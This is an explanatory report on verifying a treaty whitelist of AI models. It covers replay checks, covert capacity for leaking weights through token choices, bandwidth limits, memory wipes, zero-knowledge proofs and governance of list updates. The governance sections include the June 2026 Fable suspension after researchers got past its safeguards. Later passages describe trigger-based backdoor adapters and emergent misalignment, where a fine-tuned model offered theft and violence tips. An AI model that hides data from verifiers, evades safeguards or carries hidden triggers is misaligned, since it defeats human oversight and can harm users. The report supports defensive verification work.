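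Alternatively, the operator can keep its usual software and log the number of requests in each batch along with the other settings that affect rounding. Cankaya has built an emulator that uses such records to reproduce the arithmetic of Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model. The emulator doesn't need the original type of chip, which helps if the verifier can't obtain or trust one. It is a proof of concept, though, and he hasn't optimised its speed.

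The verifier could also accept small differences. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes such checks, developed to catch someone smuggling a model's weights out through its answers. With the random seed fixed, the genuine model has only a few plausible choices for each token, so the verifier can flag tokens that rounding is unlikely to explain.

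Cankaya and colleagues use those results to estimate how much information a cheat could hide within the tolerance. The test model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so a freely chosen token can carry about 17 bits. With the alarm set to a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, a cheat could use less than 0.5% of that capacity, or roughly 0.1 bits per token. A 1,000-token answer could then hide about 100 bits, enough for a dozen characters of plain text.

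This makes it very hard to pass off an unlisted model's answers as a listed model's. But across a whole data centre, the small allowances add up. If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens per second, the hidden capacity would be 40 megabits per second, enough to leak a 1 TB model in under three days. This is the worst case, where every chip is fully busy and the cheat controls every answer. Even so, Cankaya and colleagues consider this a far larger leak than any other that remains in the tapped cable.

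*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes to measure this leftover capacity directly. The verifier would check how well a permitted calculation predicts each token, because better predictions leave less room for the tokens to carry the results of undeclared work. Exact replay would leave almost no room, which is a strong reason to accept the overhead of deterministic serving or careful logs.

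### Limiting the data that reaches each rack

The parties can make hidden work less useful by restricting how much data enters and leaves each rack. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests disconnecting the fast cables between racks, which carry about 400 GB per second, and limiting the remaining traffic to 100 KB per second. The paper bases its estimate of what a rack needs on Google, which had computing power equivalent to about 3 million H100s in late 2025 and processed 480 trillion tokens a month. If a rack holds the equivalent of 100 H100s, that is about 6,000 tokens, or roughly 20 KB, per second for each rack.

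The right limit is much less certain than this suggests. Google's figure is an average over all its chips, many of which were probably doing other work. At the 2,000 tokens per second per chip that Cankaya and colleagues assume for a busy cluster, 100 chips would produce about 600 KB of text per second. Services that stream their answers also wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting, which would bring the total to about 40 MB per second. Images and video need even more. The parties would have to measure real traffic and perhaps make operators compress it.

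A bandwidth limit helps a whitelist mainly by delaying the arrival of unlisted weights. A 1 TB model would take 116 days to enter a rack at 100 KB per second, but only 28 hours at 10 MB per second. A small model would enter much sooner at either rate. The operator would also need a separate, fast route for loading listed models, which accepts only weights that match the list.

A traffic limit can't identify which model a rack is running. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* combines limits on each chip with random routing, which sends requests to unpredictable pods, making it harder to coordinate training between them. The design involves no replay or traffic analysis, and it could help enforce a ban on training while revealing very little about the operator's business.

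Measuring electricity doesn't identify the model either. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current flowing into a chip for 23.4 hours and fitted a statistical model to its declared work, idling and inference. The resulting monitor detected all 188 episodes in which he mixed hidden training with declared inference, after a median delay of three seconds. It can fail without warning if the operator trains a model during the initial recording. Since the monitor looks for departures from declared work, it might also notice some unlisted models, but Kimpson didn't test that.

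### Wiping the memory and reloading a listed model

A traffic limit does not remove an unlisted model that is already in a rack. The verifier could remove it by requiring the operator to wipe the rack's memory periodically and reload it from a store of listed weights. If the wipe is complete and the store contains only listed models, no unlisted model will remain in the rack. Reloading a 1 TB model over a 400-gigabit-per-second link would take 20 seconds.

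Proving that the wipe is complete is the hard part. The engineering company Amodo Design tested a method called proof of secure erasure, which makes the operator fill the memory with numbers that leave no room for anything else. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* explains how to calculate the number, or label, for each location *n*:

*L*(*n*) = *H*(*n* ‖ *L*(*p*₁) ‖ … ‖ *L*(*p*ₖ)).

Here *H* is a hash function, *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are earlier locations and ‖ means joining values together. Each label depends on earlier labels, so the operator can't calculate one without first calculating those. The verifier then asks for the labels at random locations and sets a time limit long enough to read a stored label but too short to recalculate a missing one.

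Amodo Design assumed a limit of one millisecond, which it considers generous. Its test processor could calculate 40,900 hashes in that time, so the engineers arranged the labels to make recalculating a missing one take at least 65,536 hashes. Filling 130 GiB of memory with one large arrangement would have taken about 61 hours, because the method calculates some 2,000 temporary labels for every one it keeps. Dividing the memory into smaller sections made this much faster.

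On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, the team wiped more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of main memory and an attached disk. It then ran tests on a server with Nvidia H200 chips and scaled up the results to estimate that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes without its disks and more than 24 hours with them. The company corrected its first published figures, which had left out part of the security requirement. Disks are slow because they can't sustain their advertised speed. A 1 TB disk sold as writing 4,000 MB per second averaged about 160 and took over an hour and a half to fill.

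A daily 43-minute wipe would take a rack out of service for 3% of the time, which operators might accept. A 24-hour wipe would be practical only occasionally. Keeping disks outside the racks would solve much of the problem, but Amodo Design has yet to work out how such a data centre would operate. All connected memory also has to be wiped at once, or the operator could move a hidden model from one device to another.

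The wipe has to cover almost all of the chips' memory, because a small unwiped part could hold a model. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* compares a 1 GB model with the 19,200 GB of fast memory on 100 Nvidia B100 chips. The model would take up 0.005% of that memory. Amodo Design thinks it can reduce the unwiped memory to less than 1 GiB in total, but it still has to build the software, and network switches have memory too.

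A verifier could use the same kind of timed question to confirm that listed weights are in a rack, by requesting random parts of the file and measuring how fast the answers come. Cankaya notes that reading local memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching from another server takes one or two microseconds. To his knowledge, nobody has yet demonstrated that a device on the network can reliably detect the difference.

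### Protecting the prover's secrets

In the sealed room, computers that the verifier controls process the prover's weights, code and customers' conversations. Physical isolation might limit any leak to about 1 kilobit per second, at which rate a 1 TB model would take about 250 years to leak. But a page of text describing a new training method, or a politician's conversation with a chatbot, would leak in less than half a minute.

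The prover would therefore want a much lower limit for the sealed room than the verifier needs for the whole data centre. Cankaya writes that even a few bits could matter there. A dishonest verifier could also signal one bit at a time by deliberately making its computer fail, so the parties would have to agree on how many failures would trigger an investigation. He thinks this level of security is achievable because the room could be as small as three racks. Putting a room in every data centre keeps the secrets on site, but each room adds another place where they could leak.

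The parties could also change who replays the work. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* considers having the prover do it inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, or the verifier do it inside one that the prover controls. The first arrangement keeps the secrets on the prover's own chips, but the verifier can't trust those chips' reports of which program they ran.

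*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* describes a way to learn about a workload without reading its program. A workload is compartmentalised if the operator can divide it into separate jobs, each with a small input, a small output and a limited amount of computing. Ordinary inference has this property. Given fixed weights and code, the answer to a million-token prompt depends on only about 2 MB of other data.

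Unlike an inference job, each training step starts from the weights and other values that the previous step produced. For a very large model, these can take up 10 TB, which is 5 million times as much data as the prompt for an inference job. A verifier who confirms that every job is small can therefore rule out a large training run, even if the operator uses an unusual training method designed to fool the test.

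Checking that jobs are small doesn't show that the model is on the whitelist. But the jobs all depend on a fixed copy of the weights and code that the prover has committed to. If the verifier could compare that commitment with the whitelist, the method could check both the size of the jobs and whether the model is listed. The prover would still have to show, for example with cryptography, that the jobs used the committed copy.

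### Proofs that reveal nothing else

Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the sealed room, so that none of the verifier's equipment would have to handle the weights. The prover would make them only for answers that the verifier picks afterwards. At the zkLLM system's 803 seconds per proof, one chip can produce about 108 a day. Cankaya calculated what this would achieve in his data centre of 200,000 chips, and the last column below converts his percentages into answers:

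| Chips making proofs | Share of all chips | Proofs per day | Largest false share that could escape a clean day's checks (95% confidence) | Answers per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005% | 1,100 | 0.28% | 48 million |
| 100 | 0.05% | 11,000 | 0.028% | 4.8 million |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 108,000 | 0.0028% | 480,000 |

For a model 100 times larger, he estimates that each proof would take ten times as long, so the same number of proofs would need ten times as many chips. This assumes that zkLLM's proving time keeps growing as slowly with model size as it has on the models tested so far.

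The table understates the difficulty, because zkLLM works with whole numbers and doesn't reproduce a chip's rounding exactly. One experimenter did reproduce it exactly, on tiny models, and a proof took over a million times as long as the original calculation. Simplifying the arithmetic made the proofs about ten times faster but left room to hide about 0.3 bits in each token.

The experimenter argued that proofs would be practical even if proving a token took a million times as much computing as generating it. An operator that set aside 0.1% of its computing for proofs could prove one token in every billion. If it cheated, it could expect to produce about a billion false tokens before being caught, which the experimenter estimated would amount to a few gigabytes of smuggled data.

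In the discussion that followed, a contributor to Plan A's verification scheme conceded that the planners had overestimated the computation required by assuming a proof for every token. But cryptographers had told the contributor that each proof must cover all the text the model has read so far, which could multiply the computation by another 10,000. The experimenter replied that the operator could cryptographically commit to the model's stored intermediate results from the earlier text (its "KV cache"), so that a proof would cover only the newest step.

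That reply exposed a mistake in the original estimate. A false step could then alter the new notes as well as the token, and the notes for one token take up about 30 kB. A billion false steps could carry about 30 TB, not a few gigabytes. The experimenter still thought this was tolerable if the goal was to slow down training. It looks like too much for a whitelist, since 30 TB could hold 30 copies of a model with a trillion one-byte weights.

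Newer proof systems are better suited to a whitelist. *Sable* (2026) proves inference exactly, and its verifier first compares the commitment to the weights with the expected one. A proof made with other weights fails at this step, which takes little compute. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) divides a model's calculation into chunks and proves a random selection of them, for models with up to 70 billion weights. However, it proves a standardised rerun, which is not evidence that the original run on the chip ever took place. Taps would help because they record that the answer left the data centre.

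*TensorCommitments* (2026) takes a lighter approach. The operator commits to the model's intermediate values, and the verifier then audits the arithmetic. For a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model, the operator's work added 0.97% to a calculation of about ten seconds, and the verifier's added 0.12%.

Proof systems can also contain bugs. If a designer forgets to specify a condition the calculation must meet, a dishonest prover may be able to "prove" something false. Researchers have found such errors. The parties would need to examine the proof software as carefully as the sealed room it replaced.

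### False alarms and the question of blame

A failed check doesn't show what caused the mismatch, which Cankaya points out could be cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit in a chip. If the parties routinely dismiss mismatches as faults, a cheat has a ready excuse, but the agreement will soon collapse if they treat every fault as a violation.

Even a low error rate makes small-scale cheating much harder to detect by sampling. The calculation that gave an operator with 11,000 false answers a day even odds of lasting a year assumed that a single mismatch would prove guilt. If one honest check in 10,000 fails, a verifier making 3,000 checks a day would see about 110 innocent failures in a year, and would not notice the cheating, which would add less than one on average. An operator who falsified 0.1% of its answers would still stand out, because its failures would rise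 from about two a week to more than 20.

Once a verifier is making thousands of checks a day, reducing innocent failures may be more useful than checking more answers. Exact replay produces fewer of these failures than methods that tolerate differences, which is another advantage. When a check fails, the verifier could replay other answers from the same chips and hour. A stray bit flip would probably corrupt only one answer, whereas an unlisted model would probably have produced many.

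False alarms are a bigger problem for continuous monitors because they make many more judgements. Kimpson's current monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work on one chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips would raise about 270,000 false alarms a day. One alarm is too little evidence for a reliable rate, and engineers could require several warnings in a row, but inspectors couldn't respond to anything close to 270,000 alarms a day.

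Hardware failures need a similar allowance. Cankaya and colleagues estimate from Meta's experience of training Llama 3 that a cluster of 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected failures a day. A cheat could fake some failures to send information outside, but they estimate this would carry only about 1 kilobit a day. The verifier could watch for an unusual number of failures in the traffic it already records as hashes.

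Cankaya wants the parties to test the equipment before the treaty depends on it, so they know which false alarms are typical. They would also agree in advance on a series of steps that require the prover to disclose more each time and end with a finding of error or malice. He cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons as a warning against acting on ambiguous evidence. He hasn't designed the procedure, and it may be as hard to negotiate as the whitelist, since a government accused of cheating would have strong reason to dispute the last step.

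### What exists in late 2026

Ordinary network taps are a mature technology. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse has used 60 devices to record and timestamp trading traffic in Frankfurt. Taps that two hostile governments could both rely on are much less advanced. Cankaya and colleagues simulated part of their gateway in software at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. Other researchers have cleaned packet headers at full speed using a programmable switch, but nobody has built the fixed-circuit version that Cankaya thinks a treaty would need.

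*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers what governments could install securely with a year's notice. It rates disconnecting cables and limiting bandwidth as feasible. Replay is probably feasible, although it is unclear whether the hidden capacity can be kept below 1% of traffic. Memory wipes may be impractical because they can miss only a very small amount of memory. These ratings are for slowing training. Disconnecting cables and limiting bandwidth can't identify a model, so a whitelist would have to wait for replay.

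The field is small but growing. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended a one-day meeting in May on how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of their gateway to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The demonstration would need only one server running a model, one gateway and one server checking the results.

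## Adding, changing and removing models

A whitelist would have to change even if the treaty stopped all training, because engineers would keep finding security holes in the serving programs and testers would discover dangers in already approved models. Scher, who leans towards a whitelist, doesn't set out a procedure for changing it, and Cankaya suggests only that the parties could update the tests for admission. The most detailed ideas about updates come from work on guarantee processors, small computers that would sit beside AI chips and enforce the rules.

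The possible changes differ in what could go wrong and in how much harm a delay would do:

| Change | Main risk | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | The parties approve something dangerous | Users wait, but still have the models already listed |
| A repaired version of a listed model | The repair adds an ability that nobody tested | The flawed version stays in use, or users lose the model |
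| New serving code for the same weights | The code lets operators swap or alter the weights | Attackers can exploit a known security hole |
| Removal | A government cuts off a rival's services on a pretext | A dangerous model keeps running |

### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable

In June 2026, the US government used export controls to impose what was in effect a removal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order came on 12 June and barred foreign nationals, including the company's employees, from using the models. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality.

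According to the Miami Herald (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable's safeguards. The researchers had prompted Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

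Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new safety filter, which stops the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests than before. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, gives the same sequence and reports that over 100 companies and agencies regained Mythos early. According to DW, Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively.

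Anthropic mentions no change to Fable's main weights, so an inspector who checked only the weights' hash couldn't have told whether an operator had installed the fix. Fable also passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the repaired product would have needed that model on the whitelist too.

The case also raises the question of how much evidence a removal should require. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including its less capable Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If so, withdrawing Fable reduced the danger very little, and a treaty body should compare a suspect model with the models that would remain on the list. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in finding that Fable added little danger, although it reports that government researchers who tested its safeguards also considered them extraordinarily strong.

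The company complained that the order gave no specifics, and argued that the same standard would halt almost all new releases if applied to everyone. It accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A rival government would be unlikely to accept a process that fell short of this. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that scores a method of bypassing safeguards by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A similar scale could be used under a treaty to decide whether to suspend a model or leave it running during repairs.

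### One update, step by step

Suppose List 58 is in force, and a developer wants to replace the safety filter in a listed product. Under a system based on guarantee processors, the update might go as follows:

1. The developer submits the new filter and explains the change. The proposal includes the hashes of every part of the product, so reviewers can see which parts are the same as before.
2. Testers check that the product still meets the standard for admission, and programmers read any new code.
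3. The treaty body writes List 59, which contains every permitted entry, an expiry date and the list's number. Each authority hashes the whole list and signs the hash.
4. The list travels to the data centres by any convenient route, as a licence would. Petrie and Aarne suggest one-way links for delivering frequent licences, so that no data can leave by the same path. These links could carry lists too.
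5. Each guarantee processor ignores unknown signers and repeat signatures from the same signer, then counts the valid signatures that remain. It accepts the list if there are enough of them and 59 is higher than the number in its protected memory.
6. The operator loads the new filter. The processor stores the number 59 and from then on rejects List 58, even though the signatures on List 58 are still genuine.
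7. Any chip that never received List 59 stops work when List 58 expires.

The authorities need to sign the whole list because a separate signature on each entry would remain valid after they had removed the model. Sending the whole list each time would be easy, since a list of 500 products with two 32-byte hashes per entry would take up only 32 kB.

If inspectors check records and the chips have no locks, the new list goes to the sealed auditing rooms. Cankaya's design lets auditors change their checking software without new hardware, and a simple device could first confirm that both the prover and the verifier had signed the software. The auditors would have to judge each answer by the list in force when the chips produced it, so they would need to keep every old list. They could also search old records with better software. For example, if testers discovered in May that a listed model was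 dangerous, auditors could examine its records from March.

### Who could block or force a change

Petrie and Aarne's processor accepts an update when *k* of *n* authorised parties have signed it. Any *k* parties can force a change, and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block one, because only *k* − 1 parties remain to sign it. With five equal authorities and *k* = 4, any two can block an update, and any four can impose one on the fifth.

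The United States and China would each worry about being outvoted. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that a coalition could write rules to hamper a chip or model used mainly by one state. They expect major powers to insist on a veto, so their basic design requires every member of a small group of "approvers" to sign new rules.

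They also observe that when every approver must agree to a new restriction, the most risk-tolerant one determines how safe the system is. For a whitelist, this is true only of removals, because the most cautious or most obstructive government would decide which models were added. A model that all the parties approved in good faith could stay listed because one of them had come to depend on it and would not agree to remove it.

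Different thresholds for different changes, which Petrie and Aarne's design allows, could reduce this problem. Suppose the United States and China have three votes each and three other authorities have one each, making nine:

| Change | Votes needed | Who could force it | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a model | 7 | Both superpowers and one other authority | Either superpower, or the other three together |
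| Approve a repair or new serving code | 5 | Both superpowers, or one of them and two others | Both superpowers, or one of them and two others |
| Suspend a model for 30 days | 3 | Either superpower, or the other three together | Both superpowers and one other authority |
| Remove a model permanently | 5 | Both superpowers, or one of them and two others | Both superpowers, or one of them and two others |

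These numbers are illustrative. If permanent removal also took seven votes, a single superpower could keep a model on the list even if everyone else wanted it removed. If it took only three, either superpower could remove its rival's models. Under the rules in the table, one superpower can suspend a model quickly but then has a month to persuade two other authorities that the suspension was justified. The parties would also have to forbid repeated suspensions on the same evidence, or a government could renew its suspension every month.

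A developer could exploit the lower threshold for repairs by calling a much stronger model a repair. A guarantee processor can't determine whether an update is really a repair, but it can check whether the hash of the main weights has changed, so new main weights could always require seven votes. In Petrie and Aarne's design, an update can also change who may sign future updates and how many signatures they need. Changes to these voting rules should require at least seven votes too, so that five votes aren't enough to remove the seven-vote requirement.

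Astral Codex Ten describes Plan A's eventual goal as software that would let either the United States or China halt the chips' work at any time. A government worried about one model would then have to stop all the others on the same chips, so suspending a single whitelist entry would be a useful intermediate step.

### When the parties can't agree

Expiry dates force operators to install updates. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each update might last three months. But if the parties were still arguing over the next update when the current one expired, every chip would lock. A government that had secretly found a way around its own locks could refuse to sign updates, which would disable its rivals' chips while its own kept running.

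Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller group extend the current rules. If one signature were enough, no government could coerce the others by refusing to sign. But a government could cheat by signing List 59, which removes a dangerous model, and then secretly extending List 58 for some of its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that List 59 existed.

If an extension required five of the nine votes, a secret extension would need either both superpowers or one superpower and two other authorities, and a superpower acting alone couldn't block an honest extension. A majority rule would be less reassuring with only three equal approvers, because two of them could threaten to withhold an extension unless the third met their demands.

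The parties could also have chips report which list they hold, but a government might claim that some of its chips had gone missing in transit. Or they could keep each authority's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers every signature and will not sign conflicting lists, though this needs more research. Petrie and Aarne note that an authority's signature proves that it signed an update, but proving that it did *not* sign one would probably require evidence from every device that holds its key.

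Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting the shutdown, on the grounds that AI development should continue only if all the major powers consent. That makes more sense for research chips than for a whitelist of everyday services that a hospital or tax office may depend on. Permanently licensing a few models as a fallback would make a deadlock less harmful.

Some changes to the lists could be forbidden to everyone. In David Dalrymple's original vision for these processors, the rules would limit what later rules could do, for example by preventing any future requirement that chips report to the authorities. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) concludes that key parts of his vision are probably infeasible in early versions. A processor could easily enforce "no removal without five votes", but "no list may put one country at a disadvantage" is too vague to turn into code.

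A simpler restriction is a ratchet, where the rules can only become more permissive. Chip owners could then ignore any update they disliked, so nobody could use the list against them. Aarne and Petrie describe a version that begins by banning all large workloads and then adds exceptions, which is close to a whitelist that can only grow. A ratchet would suit an early list of a few well-understood models, but the parties could never remove a model that turned out to be dangerous.

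### Making sure old versions stay gone

An operator who wants to keep using a removed model can delay installing the new list until the old one expires. If lists last three months and the parties remove a model at a random time, the operator gains six weeks on average and three months at most. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state that delays after the others have updated is the only one still able to do the forbidden work. Monthly lists would cut the average gain to about two weeks but require twelve rounds of signatures a year. The parties could instead issue short licences that specify a minimum list number, so that a chip needing a new licence would also need the latest list.

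Personal computers have faced this problem too. Secure boot, which became common on PCs with Windows 8 in 2012, checks the software that starts the computer against a list of trusted keys and hashes and a list of revoked ones. In July 2020 researchers revealed BootHole, a flaw in the program that starts most Linux computers. Revoking the affected versions added three certificates and 150 hashes to the revocation list, which took up about a third of the 32 kB that computers typically have for it. Developers responded by giving each version of the program a generation number and having computers reject any version whose number was below a minimum. The numbering of treaty lists would work in much the same way, and a processor would need to store only one number, however many models the parties had removed.

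A later case shows that a fix can fail if the old version remains valid. Microsoft fixed a flaw in the Windows start-up software in January 2022 but didn't revoke the flawed version. In March 2023 researchers described BlackLotus, malware that used its own copy of the flawed version to get past secure boot on fully updated machines. Microsoft released revocations that May but left them off by default, because they would have stopped older recovery disks from working.

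A treaty body would face similar pressure to leave old entries on the list, because some operators would need time to switch and others would have built products on the old version. The body should therefore set a removal date for the old version when it approves the repaired one. Operators could run either version until that date, after which the processors would reject the old one even if some operators weren't ready.

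### Security fixes for frozen software

If a list entry includes the hash of the serving program, even a one-line security fix changes the hash, so the patched program is not on the list. Until the parties approve the new hash, the operator must either run software with a known vulnerability or shut down the service. Running unpatched software is becoming more dangerous as attackers get faster. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts.

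Reviewing a security fix can make the danger worse. The developer has to show the fix to several governments before installing it, and anyone who compares the old and new code can see where the flaw is. A reviewer could tell their country's hackers, who could exploit the flaw until the update is installed. The parties could keep the review team small and require it to finish within a day or two, but they couldn't rule out a leak.

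The guarantee processor's own software is an even harder case. Aarne and Petrie warn that a flaw in it might let a state unlock large numbers of chips very quickly. They suggest that early versions could expire after about a month, so that owners have to install fixes soon after release.

Approving some repairs in advance could speed them up. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices that use AI. The manufacturer submits a plan describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what their effects could be. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but it must apply again for anything outside the plan. In February 2020 the FDA authorised such a plan along with software that helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. Congress wrote these plans into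 law in December 2022, and the FDA issued its final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024.

The FDA can punish a manufacturer that breaks its plan. A treaty body has less power over a government, so it should approve changes in advance only where the verifier can check that they stayed within the plan. Two kinds of repair look suitable:

- A fix to the part of a serving program that handles network traffic should leave the model's answers unchanged. With deterministic serving, reviewers could run 10,000 recorded questions through the old and new programs and require identical answers. This wouldn't rule out code that waits for a secret phrase, so the approval should be temporary while programmers read the code.
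- A developer could add a safety filter without removing the old one, and have the product refuse a request if *either* filter objects. The new product would then block everything the old one blocked, whatever the new filter did. The serving program would have to prevent the new filter from doing anything except block requests, in case it was really an unlisted model.

Splitting the serving program in two would also help. A small core could load the weights and do the calculations, while a larger outer program handled users' connections. If the core prevented the outer program from changing the weights or running its own code on the AI chip, operators could repair the outer program without asking permission. Most of the program would then be outside the list, though auditors would still need to know which version had been running. The parties would have to examine the core very carefully,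 since an undetected security hole in it would let an operator run an unlisted model.

### Slow review and frequent releases

Treaty bodies are used to much slower changes. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists controlled chemicals in schedules, with the strictest controls on Schedule 1. Attackers used a novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, and on 16 October the United States, Canada and the Netherlands responded by proposing to add two families of chemicals to Schedule 1. OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records that the treaty's Executive Council recommended the change in January 2019, but one member state objected, so the decision went to the annual conference of all members. The conference adopted the change on 27 November. Costanzi Research explains that the rules required a 180-day wait after the official notification,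 so the change took effect on 7 June 2020. The process took 600 days from the proposal, and these were the first additions since the treaty came into force in 1997, according to Chemistry World.

TribLive's *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list* reports that Russia at first objected to the Western proposal, then relented after making its own. OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) shows that Russia's first version also met an objection. Russia consulted the three Western governments and submitted a revised version in September 2019, and the conference adopted both proposals on the same day. A treaty body that needed American and Chinese consent might end up approving models in similar pairs.

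AI developers change their products far more often. The other models Anthropic tested against the Amazon report in June included Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Anthropic changed Fable's safeguards within three weeks of its release, and by early December, less than six months after the release of Mythos 5, the UK's AI Security Institute had reported on Mythos 5.2. If models kept improving at that pace and approval took 600 days, the newest listed model would be at least three releases behind.

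That delay might be acceptable or even welcome for new models, since the treaty is meant to slow AI down, but it would be much harder to accept for repairs. Suppose ten developers each release a new model twice a year, in three precisions, and update their serving code every two weeks. The treaty body would receive 60 applications for new weights and 260 for new code each year. If reviewing a set of weights took eight weeks, about nine sets would be under review at any time. If reviewing code took two weeks, every developer would always be one update behind.

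A halt on training would remove most of the 60 applications but none of the 260, so even the strictest treaty would need a permanent staff to review software. Governments could vote on new models a few times a year, but the staff would need authority to approve routine repairs within days.

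## Fine-tuned and other derived models

Customers also change models by fine-tuning them, which means continuing their training on a fairly small set of new examples. A hospital might fine-tune a chatbot on its own letters so that new drafts follow the house style, and a software company might do the same with its code. Even a few minutes of fine-tuning changes the weights, so the model's hash no longer matches the one on the whitelist. A strict whitelist, which requires an exact match, therefore forbids an ordinary commercial practice. But accepting every model derived from a listed one would allow changes that can undo the properties for which the parties listed the original.

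The risk from fine-tuning a listed model depends on why the parties listed it. If they listed a small model because it is too weak to do AI research, fine-tuning it on hospital letters won't give it that ability. Fine-tuning is riskier for a strong model that was listed because it refuses to do such research. Developers usually train refusals into a model late and fairly lightly, and more training can remove them while leaving the ability in place. A single rule on fine-tuning would probably be too strict for the weak model or too loose for the strong one.

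### Adapters

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. A method that uses fewer computing resources leaves the main weights unchanged and trains an adapter instead. In the most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the adapter adds a correction to some of the model's tables of weights.

For example, a table *W* with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns holds 100 million weights. The developer trains a tall table *B* (10,000 by 16) and a wide table *A* (16 by 10,000), and the model then uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. *B* and *A* each hold 160,000 numbers, so the adapter has 320,000 in all, or 0.32% as many as *W*. The number 16 is the adapter's "rank".

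The product *BA* is a 10,000 by 10,000 table, so the adapter can change all 100 million weights. It can't change them independently, because every change must be a mixture of the same 16 patterns. This is often enough, since the model already has most of the abilities it needs and the adapter only has to alter when it uses them. For example, a model that can already write German needs only a small change to answer in it.

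Limiting the size of adapters would give little protection. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) taught a small model to answer in German whenever a prompt contained a particular name, and succeeded with adapters of every rank they tried, from 64 down to 1. A rank-1 adapter for the table above would have only 20,000 numbers.

Companies like adapters because one copy of the main model can serve many customers. The chip calculates *Wx* once, then adds the customer's *B*(*Ax*), which takes about 0.3% more arithmetic. Adapters' small size also helps cheats, because small files transfer quickly. If a model with a trillion weights consisted entirely of such tables, a full set of rank-16 adapters would take up 6.4 GB at 16 bits per number. At 10 MB per second, the set could enter a rack in 11 minutes, while the main weights would take more than a day.

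An operator can also merge an adapter into the main weights by storing *W* + *BA* as a new table. The merged file is as large as the original and has a different hash. A whitelist that allowed adapters would have to require operators to store them separately from the main weights, so that an inspector could match each to its own entry.

### How much tuning the MIRI draft would allow

Scher and colleagues count fine-tuning as a training run, so it needs approval above 10²² FLOP. Their 10²³ FLOP cap on further training is aimed mainly at models that predate the agreement. They think governments can stop people from making large modifications even to models whose weights are already public.

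By the rule of thumb that training takes 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP, the two limits would allow the following amounts of text:

| Weights in the model | Tokens before approval is needed | Tokens at the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 170 billion | 1.7 trillion |
| 100 billion | 17 billion | 170 billion |
| 1 trillion | 1.7 billion | 17 billion |

The cap is therefore loosest for small models, which an operator could retrain almost from scratch. It limits how much new ability someone can add to a large model, but changing a model's behavior takes far less compute. Training a trillion-weight model once on 5,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each (5 million tokens in total) would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 0.3% of the amount that requires approval.

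Inspectors would also have to add up the compute used in successive runs on the same model. Otherwise an operator could do twenty runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP each and go well over the cap without asking permission.

A compute limit also relies on people changing models by training them, which may not remain the case. thezvi's newsletter *AI #193* reports that OpenAI's Astra can directly and usefully edit a language model's weights. Lawyers could argue about whether such an edit is a "training run", which the draft defines as a process that optimises weights by search or learning. The edited file would have a new hash either way, so a whitelist would catch a change that a compute limit might miss.

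### Training data that looks harmless

A treaty could permit fine-tuning on data approved in advance, but people can't reliably predict a model's behaviour by reading its training data.

In 2025 Owain Evans and his colleagues fine-tuned a well-behaved model to write insecure code. As Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts, the model also became immoral in general, and its tips for making money all involved theft and violence. Researchers call this "emergent misalignment". An inspector could have seen that the code was bad, but more recent experiments use training data that would look much less suspicious.

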